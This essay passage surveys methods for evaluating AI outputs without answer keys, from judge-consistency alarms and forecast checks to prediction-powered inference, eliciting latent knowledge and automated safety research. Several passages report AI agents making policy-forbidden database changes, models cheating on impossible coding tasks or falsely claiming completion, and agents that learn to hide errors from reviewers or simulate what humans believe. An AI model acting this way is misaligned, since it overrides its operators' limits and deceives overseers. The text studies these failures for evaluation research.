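This bound is weaker than the estimates that assume independent errors, but it still holds when that assumption fails. In the earlier example of three judges who were each 70 per cent accurate and often shared a verdict, the estimate wrongly put their accuracy at 88 per cent. Any two of those judges disagree on 21 per cent of questions, so at least one of them is at most 89.5 per cent accurate.

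### Alarms without an answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out which scores are possible given a record of judges' marks. Three numbers describe the performance of a judge who marks ten answers: how many answers are right, how many of the right answers the judge marks "right", and how many of the wrong answers the judge marks "wrong". Before anyone sees the marks, there are 286 possible combinations of these numbers.

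Now suppose the judge marks four answers "right" and six "wrong". There are two ways to count the right answers that it marked "wrong", and they must give the same result:

right answers − right answers marked "right" = "wrong" marks − wrong answers marked "wrong".

This equation leaves 35 combinations. It excludes, for example, a case where seven answers are right and the judge correctly marks three answers "right" and one "wrong". The judge's other five "wrong" marks would then be on right answers, leaving only two right answers that it could have marked "right". But the 35 include a perfect score and a score of zero for the judge, so one judge's totals don't rule out any overall accuracy.

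With two or more judges, the equations can be used to check whether every judge meets a minimum accuracy. The evaluator chooses the minimum, which applies separately to right answers and to wrong answers. For every possible number of right answers, a program then checks whether the judges could all have met it. If there is no number for which they could have, at least one judge is below the minimum, and the program raises an alarm.

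Suppose one judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers, another passes 400, and the standard requires each judge to identify at least 75 per cent of the right answers and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. The first judge marks only 200 answers wrong, so it can meet the standard only if there are at most 266 wrong answers, and therefore at least 734 right ones. The second judge passes only 400, so it can meet the standard only if there are at most 533 right answers. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one judge falls below the standard and the alarm sounds. The same calculation triggers the alarm for any standard above 60 per cent.

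This alarm uses only the judges' totals, but comparing their marks answer by answer can reveal more. Two judges who each pass 500 of the 1,000 answers have identical totals, but if each passes the answers the other fails, their accuracies must add up to 100 per cent. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) notes that exact scores can be calculated under the further assumption that judges err independently.

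Corrada-Emmanuel tried the alarm on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two chatbot responses or declare a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. GPT-4 chose the first response 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties. The panel's figures were 5, 10 and 10. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any standard above 46 per cent would have set off the alarm.

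The counts in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) don't support that figure. The first response could really have been better in the 6 comparisons where at least one judge chose it. The second could have been better in the 10 where both judges chose it and in 5 of the 6 where GPT-4 chose it and the panel declared a tie, and the other 4 comparisons could have been ties. In those three groups, the panel would be right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4, and GPT-4 on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4. Both judges would be at least two-thirds accurate on every kind of comparison, so the alarm should sound only for standards above two-thirds, not at 50 per cent. Any higher standard would allow at most 5 comparisons where the first response was better, 14 where the second was and 4 ties, which makes 23 instead of 25.

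A standard of 70 per cent would therefore have set off a justified alarm. GPT-4 recognised only one of seven ties, as determined by a vote of human experts. The logic can show that some judge is below the standard, but not that a judge is this bad. A test on 25 comparisons with one AI judge illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it would help in practice.

The alarm also assumes that every question has a correct answer, so it may sound because some questions have none. Human experts on MT-Bench agree about 80 per cent of the time. If every comparison has a correct answer, two experts who agree 80 per cent of the time cannot both be more than 90 per cent accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report how accurate all of them could have been, given their disagreements. That seems more informative than the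 usual agreement rate.

### Contradictions in one system's forecasts

The same reasoning applies to a single system that answers related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that Argentina wins the World Cup at 50 per cent. The chance that Argentina survives the group stage must then be at least 50 per cent. If the forecaster gives a lower figure, we know before the tournament is played that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

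Logical consistency can show that probabilities are wrong even though one event can't refute them. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance each of winning an election that one of them must win. If the forecaster will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the chosen party wins, a trader can sell one bet on each party, collect $1.20, pay out $1 and keep 20 cents whoever wins. The forecasts also get a worse Brier score than two forecasts of 50 per cent, whichever party wins. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The two forecasts of 60 per cent score 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 in total, and two forecasts of 50 per cent score 0.50.

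So anyone could improve these forecasts without knowing anything about politics, though only slightly. A forecaster who gives the Democrats 99 per cent and the Republicans 1 per cent is consistent but still scores 1.96 if the Republicans win.

Fluri and colleagues found many contradictions in GPT-4's forecasts. In 10.9 per cent of 175 pairs, its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent. The researchers also asked for the probabilities of two events A and B, and of each given the other. By Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A), but GPT-4's figures for the two sides differed by more than 0.04 in 58.8 per cent of cases. Telling the model to answer each question together with its opposite cut the negation failures to 2.9 per cent, but made its answers to different wordings of the same question slightly less consistent.

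Chess experiments by Fluri and colleagues show that people can prove a system has made errors even when it plays far better than they do. The program Leela Chess Zero plays above human level and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When neither side has pawns or can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Yet in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, it changed the program's rating by more than 0.5. A beginner can see that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, though even a grandmaster might not know which. The researchers add that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no errors.

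*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) examines whether consistency can also indicate how accurate a forecaster is. It uses ten checks and measures each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee from it in a standard model of a betting market. Forecasts of 50 per cent for an event and 60 per cent for its negation give a profit of about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent also add up to 10 points away from 100, but they give a profit of nearly 0.06 because the measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

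In a comparison of 2024 language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions with known outcomes, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as one on conditional probabilities, but results on other checks had little relation to accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profits. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they became no more accurate. This is probably because ability makes models both more consistent and more accurate, so increasing consistency alone doesn't improve accuracy. A developer who trains a model to pass the checks may make consistency useless as a sign of ability without improving the forecasts.

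### Looking for truth inside a model

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find correct answers as well as to expose wrong ones. A language model may have learned something that its outputs don't reflect, for example because it repeats a common misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for such information in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. CCS does this without being given any correct answers.

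CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". It then trains a *probe*, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives the "Yes" text probability p⁺ and the "No" text p⁻, training minimises the average of

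[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 50 per cent. The argument for the method was that truth is consistent in this way and few other features in a language model are.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy the same conditions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms are then zero for every question, so this probe does as well as one that is always right. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a simple probe might be unable to compute the feature.

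Experiments showed that the problem also arises in practice. Farquhar and colleagues used probes on the activations of the model Chinchilla to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each text reported whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

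As in the three-judge calculation, swapping "true" and "false" throughout changes nothing that the method can measure. Burns and colleagues choose whichever of the two labellings is more than 50 per cent accurate, which requires some known answers.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a stronger kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. It scores a set of labels as

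α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

For example, consider four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labelling 2 and 4 true and 1 and 3 false is logically consistent, and so is the opposite labelling. But a model that has learned how people use the word "harmless" gives the first labelling a higher probability. The pretrained model therefore provides a reason to prefer one of the two mirror-image solutions, which CCS lacks.

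There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so it can correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from an answer key or from people:

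| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on coherent labels | Best CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

For the first two tasks, the reference labels come from an answer key, and for Alpaca they come from individual human raters. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, the method was about 80 per cent accurate and people about 60. This is the most relevant result for evaluation beyond human ability, because the answers were known but people were bad at finding them. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on human labels, but another AI model scored the comparison,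 so the scores measure agreement with that model.

The method failed on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was asked only which of two poems was better, and its labels were no more accurate than chance. Coherence can't recover a standard that the model has no reason to associate with the question.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods achieve similar results. On the maths and Alpaca tasks, they took a model's first guesses, removed the contradictions and trained the model on the rest. This nearly matched training on the reference labels, so success on these tasks is weak evidence for mutual predictability in particular. Some of the TruthfulQA score may come from the answer key, because the rule for spotting contradictions used information about which responses had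 the same truth value.

An attempt to reproduce the original method also ran into trouble. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent. Someone with the correct answers could have stopped the search at 75 per cent, but the method is meant for people who don't have them.

### Where the extracted answers go wrong

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models in less favourable conditions. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, which takes more compute, they used a method in which a model labels examples repeatedly, each time using its previous labels as a guide. They also tested CCS and other probes.

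One test used maths problems altered so that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent in the model. In another test, the methods labelled politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect. For nearly all the methods, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

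Another difficulty is that real data may contain few examples of the fault an evaluator wants to find. When 99 or 100 per cent of the computer commands used for training were safe, methods trained on them were poor at telling safe commands from malicious ones. Given one of each, they would rank the safe one higher at most 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the maths problems, though, some probes did just as well after training only on incorrect solutions, so imbalance isn't always harmful.

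Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed truth value. Ideally a method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions, but all the methods gave the opinions scores about as confident as those for the maths. An evaluator with only the scores couldn't tell which were meaningful. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in the applications that matter most, because nobody there has the answers needed to detect them.

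### Why consistency needs a further premise

Ten logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all of them consistent but only one correct. If an evaluator also asks the negation of each question, there are about a million possible sets, and the rule that a question and its negation need opposite answers eliminates all but 1,024. Any set that breaks the rule contains an error, provided that the questions have correct answers. But there are still as many candidates as there were without the negations, including the set in which every answer is wrong.

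More checks help only where the questions are logically related, and they can never exclude a false set of answers that would be true in some other possible world. Unless coherence is itself the standard, as some philosophers hold in ethics, each method needs a premise that connects consistency to the truth:

- *Agreement between judges*: the judges' errors are unrelated, and most of the judges do better than chance.
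- *Consistent forecasts*: the correlation between consistency and accuracy on settled questions also holds for the open ones.
- *CCS*: truth is the most prominent feature left in the activations after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, an assumption that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies as implicit in the method.
- *Mutual predictability*: what the pretrained model already finds probable is close to the process that generates the data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed under that condition.

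The condition for mutual predictability plausibly holds for school mathematics, because the training text contains many correct examples, but it is doubtful for questions on which most of that text is wrong. A model trained only on physics written before 1880 would easily predict the label "true" for the claim that light needs a medium, given the labels on other claims about waves. Those labels would fit together very well, so the method would accept the claim even though it is false.

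## Extending trust from answers that can be checked

Experts can usually establish the correct answers to some of the questions an AI system has answered, even if not to most. They can use those few answers to correct a cheap judge's marks on thousands of others, and statisticians can calculate how accurate the result will be. The calculation assumes that the answers the experts checked resemble the rest.

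### Correcting a cheap judge

Suppose an AI judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge then both mark another 100 answers, chosen at random from the same source. The judge passes 82 and the experts pass 74. They disagree on 12 answers, of which the judge passed 10 and the experts passed 2. If the experts are right, the judge's pass rate on these 100 answers was 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 72 per cent.

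Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this correction into a general method. With a mark of 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the estimate of the system's accuracy is

average judge's mark on the unchecked answers − average of (judge's mark − true mark) on the checked answers.

On average, this estimate equals the true accuracy, however bad the judge is, because the judge's bias appears in both terms and cancels. The proof requires the checked and unchecked answers to be independent draws from the same distribution. The judge must also not have learned from the answers used in the calculation.

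The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays through the luck of the draw, depends on how much the judge's mistakes vary. On the checked answers the judge's mark minus the true mark is 1 ten times, −1 twice and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The variance of the judge's marks on the 10,000 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore

√(0.1136/100 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.034,

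or 3.4 percentage points. The experts' checks alone would give an estimate of 74 per cent with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/100), or 4.4 points. To match the corrected estimate without the judge, the experts would have to check about 167 answers, so the judge is worth about 1.7 times the labels.

A million more marks from the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 checked answers.

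The method works well when predictions are good and labels are hard to get. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to deforestation in the Amazon, where satellite images give a prediction for every parcel of land, but confirming a prediction often requires a field visit. They needed 21 confirmed parcels to show that there had been some deforestation, compared with 35 without the predictions. Treating the predictions as correct gave a narrow range that missed the true figure.

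A bad judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge in the example tossed a coin for every answer, the standard error would rise to 6.7 points, compared with 4.4 from the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. The best weight for the coin-tossing judge is zero. In the original example it is about 0.76, which gives an estimate of 72.5 per cent, as precise as one from about 1.8 times as many expert labels without the judge.

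### Why the savings are limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Both the true marks and the judge's marks are either "right" or "wrong".
- The checked and unchecked answers are independent random draws from the same distribution.
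- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true accuracy on average.
- The judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

The limit holds no matter how many answers the judge marks. The best possible gain is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Under the last condition, ρ² is at most one half, so the gain is at most 2.

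High accuracy isn't enough to make a judge useful. Suppose that 950 of a model's 1,000 answers are right. A judge that fails all 50 wrong answers and 50 of the right ones is 95 per cent accurate, the same as the model, but only half the answers it marks wrong are actually wrong. Using this judge is as useful as having about 1.9 times as many labels. Another judge passes 95 per cent of the answers at random. It is correct about 90 per cent of the time and passes the right number of answers on average, but it provides no information about which answers are right, so it saves no labels.

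In the earlier example, the judge agrees with the experts on 88 per cent of answers, while the system is only about 72 per cent accurate, so the last condition fails and the limit of two doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit of 2/ε for prediction-powered inference when the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system. With 12 mistakes to the system's 26, that limit is about 4.3, but the actual gain is only 1.8.

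Their experiments gave similar results. On two benchmarks, the possible gain almost always stayed below a factor of two, even for judges somewhat better than the model they evaluated. It was larger when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Larger gains are also possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

Skipping the correction can put models in the wrong order because, as Kim and colleagues found, a judge that uses its own answers as the key underrates models better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 84 per cent of a set of yes-no questions correctly. Model A gets all of those right plus another 5 per cent of the set, and Model B gets all of those right plus another 10 per cent. Model B is more accurate, but when both are marked against the judge's answers, Model A scores 95 per cent and Model B scores 90.

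### A guarantee for the next answer

People who use an AI system often care more about whether they can trust its next answer than about its average accuracy. *Conformal calibration* uses a set of questions with checked answers to give a guarantee about the answer to a new question.

In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a system the same question several times, for example ten, and ranks its answers by how often they appear. The score for each checked question is the rank of its highest-ranked acceptable answer, so a question scores 1 if the most common answer is acceptable.

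Suppose an evaluator has scored 99 questions and wants to be right 95 per cent of the time. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. If that score is 2, she keeps the system's two most common answers to each new question. The probability that at least one of them is acceptable is then at least 95 per cent.

This works because the new question's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the 95th of the checked ones. The argument requires the 100 questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, but it assumes nothing about how difficult they are or what mistakes the system makes. The questions are exchangeable if the checked ones are chosen at random, but usually not if they are chosen because people know the answers.

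Mouzouni also summarises each system's performance as a "reliability level". This is the number of checked questions on which the most common answer is right, divided by one more than the number checked. If 90 of 99 are right, the level is 90 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 94.6 per cent on school mathematics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5 per cent on a test of general knowledge. To calculate a level, a person only has to confirm or reject the most common answer to each of 50 to 100 questions.

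The level is within 1/(n + 1) of the true figure on average over all the sets of n questions the evaluator might have drawn. With 99 questions that margin is one percentage point, but any particular set could easily be off by three. The guarantee is also an average over new questions. If one question in ten is about geometry and the rest are about algebra, a system that is always right about algebra and always wrong about geometry will be right 90 per cent of the time. That figure would badly mislead someone with a geometry question.

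### A judge that misses one kind of failure

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how a judge's mistakes can be concentrated in one kind of case. In 2,160 simulated conversations, AI agents handled requests from airline and retail customers and could change records in a database. The benchmark scored the agents by comparing the final database with the correct one, while an AI judge read the conversations and passed or failed the agents. The judge repeated its verdicts 98.2 per cent of the time but agreed with the benchmark only 56.2 per cent of the time.

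Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when the company's policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer wasn't entitled to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read, and giving it the policy didn't help. A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11 without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also failed most of the conversations the agents had handled correctly.

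A simple rule caught all 11 cases by checking whether the database had changed when it shouldn't have. But the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was expected, and a real company wouldn't have that key. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely, but enough to show that it was poor at detecting this failure.

Without extra safeguards, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3 per cent of airline conversations and 0.8 per cent of retail ones. If experts checked only 100 retail conversations, they would expect to find about one forbidden change. A correction based on those conversations would contain almost no information about the judge's main weakness in airline conversations.

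### Differences that statistics can correct

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for two kinds of difference between the distributions of checked and unchecked answers.

An evaluator can correct for a known difference in the mix of questions between checked and unchecked answers. Suppose long proofs make up a fifth of the checked answers but half of the unchecked ones. The evaluator can count each checked long proof 2.5 times and each checked short one 0.625 times, provided that the relationship between a proof and its correctness is the same in both groups. This doesn't work if nobody has checked any long proofs.

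The other is a difference in the share of right answers. In the original example, the judge passed 72 of the 74 right answers (97 per cent) and 10 of the 26 wrong ones (38 per cent). Suppose those two pass rates stay the same on a harder set of answers, and the judge passes 62 per cent of the set. The earlier formula for a judge with known error rates then gives the system an accuracy of about 40 per cent. Subtracting the 8 points by which the judge overestimated accuracy in the original example would give 54 per cent.

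*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. But an evaluator still has to know the rates for the group being evaluated. Wrong answers to harder questions may well be more convincing. If the judge passed 60 per cent of those wrong answers instead of 38, the system's accuracy on the harder set would be only about 5 per cent.

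The checked answers must therefore resemble the unchecked ones at least in how the judge treats them. This is doubtful for open research questions, because the experts can check answers only to the questions they can answer. The standard error of 3.4 points doesn't reflect that doubt, since it measures only random sampling variation.

### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have inferred that the diamond is gone, while people watching the camera would believe it was still there.

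The owners want to train a second model, the reporter, to read the first system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* works out what the system knows about the diamond and reports it.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

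The two reporters give the same answer in every case that people can check correctly, because what people believe in those cases is true. They differ only when people would be fooled, which is when the owners most need the truth. This is another identifiability problem, since no number of correctly checked cases can show which reporter training has produced.

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If the owners are fooled in one case out of 1,000 and give the wrong answer, the human simulator matches all 1,000 answers but the direct translator matches only 999, so training favours the wrong reporter.

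An AI judge trained on expert marks could likewise learn either to recognise correct answers or to predict which answers experts would pass. Prediction-powered inference also depends on the experts being right. If they systematically pass a certain kind of faulty proof, the corrected estimate will approach the share of proofs they would pass, which is higher than the share that are correct.

Checked cases alone can't determine what a model has learned, but that doesn't mean training will produce a human simulator. Models might tend to learn direct translation because it is simpler, for example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to encourage this and looked for a plausible situation in which each would fail. Experiments can partly answer whether current models generalise in the right way.

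### What experiments show about transfer

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried such an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when people train a system more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of people. They trained a model of roughly GPT-2's ability on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained GPT-4 on correct answers to see how well it could do.

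Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*. If the weak model is 60 per cent accurate and GPT-4 trained on correct answers is 90 per cent accurate, GPT-4 recovers half the gap if it reaches 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels. On language tasks, the strong model usually did better than its weak supervisor. When the training also reinforced the strong model's own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap where the gap was largest. In predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, the strong model typically recovered only about 10 per cent.

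These results show that a model can learn more than its supervisor knows. But Burns and colleagues pointed out that a strong model may imitate human mistakes more easily than a weak model's mistakes, because it was trained on so much human writing. Its training text may also have contained correct answers to questions like those in the tests, but it wouldn't contain answers to questions that nobody has answered.

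Later work gives conditions under which a strong model must improve on its supervisor. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur measure error by the average squared difference from the truth. They assume that the functions the strong model can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set, and that the true function is one of them. If the strong model learns the function closest to the weak labels, then

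strong model's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − disagreement between the two.

For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the two models disagree by 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15. The disagreement can be measured without ground truth, so the bound guarantees an improvement. This doesn't help in the human-simulator case, because a strong model that can reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly will do so, and the disagreement will be zero.

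Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging for evaluators who can check only easy answers, though the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions too.

### Validators for unsolved questions

In *UQ* ("Unsolved Questions"), Fan Nie, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a benchmark of 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They built AI validators to select which proposed answers experts should review. The validators combine several checks, such as looking for errors of fact or logic and trying to reconstruct the question from the answer.

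Since the 500 questions had no answer key, Nie and colleagues developed the validators on difficult questions with known answers. The best model's answers passed validation on only 15 per cent of the unsolved questions. Experts began checking the answers that passed and found some were correct. The validators therefore filter answers for experts, who still have to decide whether each one is right.

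Even if a validator has the same error rates on unsolved questions as on solved ones, the answers it passes may be right much less often. Suppose it passes 80 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of the proposed answers to the solved questions are right, 77 per cent of those it passes will be right. If only 2 per cent of the proposed answers to the unsolved questions are right, the figure falls to 14 per cent.

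Evaluators could also use questions that people have only recently answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research completed after the agents' training data ends. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests something similar for forecasting, with models trained only on text from before a certain date. These questions resemble open ones more closely than exam questions do, because the model can't have read the answers, but they are still limited to questions that people managed to answer.

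### The dispute over automated safety research

The plan to have AI agents research whether their successors are safe depends heavily on this kind of transfer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if none of the agents is scheming. Their argument, published in May 2026, runs as follows:

1. The research has to produce a well-calibrated safety assessment of the next agent, and the assessment has to show a low risk.
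2. This involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers have to judge what substitutes such as honesty tests show about a powerful agent, and they have to combine many results whose errors may be related.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss. Even correct results may be combined into an overconfident assessment.
4. These errors are likely to be harder to find than the errors in human research.
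5. Researchers can't rely on trial and error to correct them, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous agent before anyone notices.
6. Agents therefore have to perform these tasks reliably the first time. Training them on human approval isn't enough. The alternatives are to rely on transfer from easier tasks or to help people judge harder ones, and both have unsolved problems.

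Combining results is harder than it may seem because studies can share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is false, that chance is at least 5 per cent.

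Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise. One is that training rewards agents for satisfying reviewers. If reviewers can spot 90 of every 100 errors, an agent may learn to avoid those 90 and keep making the other ten, so that its work looks flawless. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. They may also produce more work than people can review carefully, repeat one another's errors because they share training, and eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

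These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how many errors survive review in AI research compared with human research. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29 per cent of the time. These findings show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but they support the third premise only indirectly, because people caught the faults.

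The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already given a more hopeful analysis in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes research that experiments or formal methods can test from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a good record of evaluating experimental science, and he thinks much safety research resembles it. AI agents could therefore do this kind of research first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research, including tools for examining how models work internally.

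Carlsmith also sets a lower target than a guarantee about arbitrarily powerful AI, since the agents he has in mind need only match the best human researchers. If people could recognise a solution to the safety problem produced by human researchers, they might also recognise one produced by such agents. He admits the comparison isn't exact, because people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but may not have it about an AI system.

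This is a good reply for experiments that other researchers can repeat. It is weaker for the final safety assessment, which Carlsmith agrees is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first research agents without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues answer that even experiments that seem straightforward involve many judgements about what to test and what the results mean.

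Both sides would also have to establish how well skills and methods transfer from research that can be checked to research that can't. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by studying how models generalise from tasks people can evaluate well to tasks they can't. He acknowledges that methods for evaluating conceptual research are harder to test, because the truth is less accessible and experts disagree about quality. Researchers might have to test those methods in other fields and hope that the results also apply to conceptual research.

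Errors matter more when each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Forethought asks how people could ensure that small errors in the first AI systems shrink rather than grow as the process continues. If each assessment had a 95 per cent chance of being right, provided that all the earlier ones were, ten in a row would all be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

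## Checking an answer one could not have produced

When evaluators can check an answer directly, they don't have to rely on transfer from easier questions. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond every existing computer, but a laptop can multiply two proposed factors in a fraction of a second. The result of this check doesn't depend on who proposed the factors or how often the proposer has been wrong before.

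### A random test for a long calculation

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, without recomputing it. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. Suppose an AI system claims that the product is C. The evaluator tosses a coin n times to make a random vector r, a column of n zeros and ones, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires three matrix-vector products, each taking only about n² multiplications.

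If C is right, the two results always match. For an example where C is wrong, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry of C should be 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the evaluator misses it. She misses it whenever the second entry of r is 0, which is half the time.

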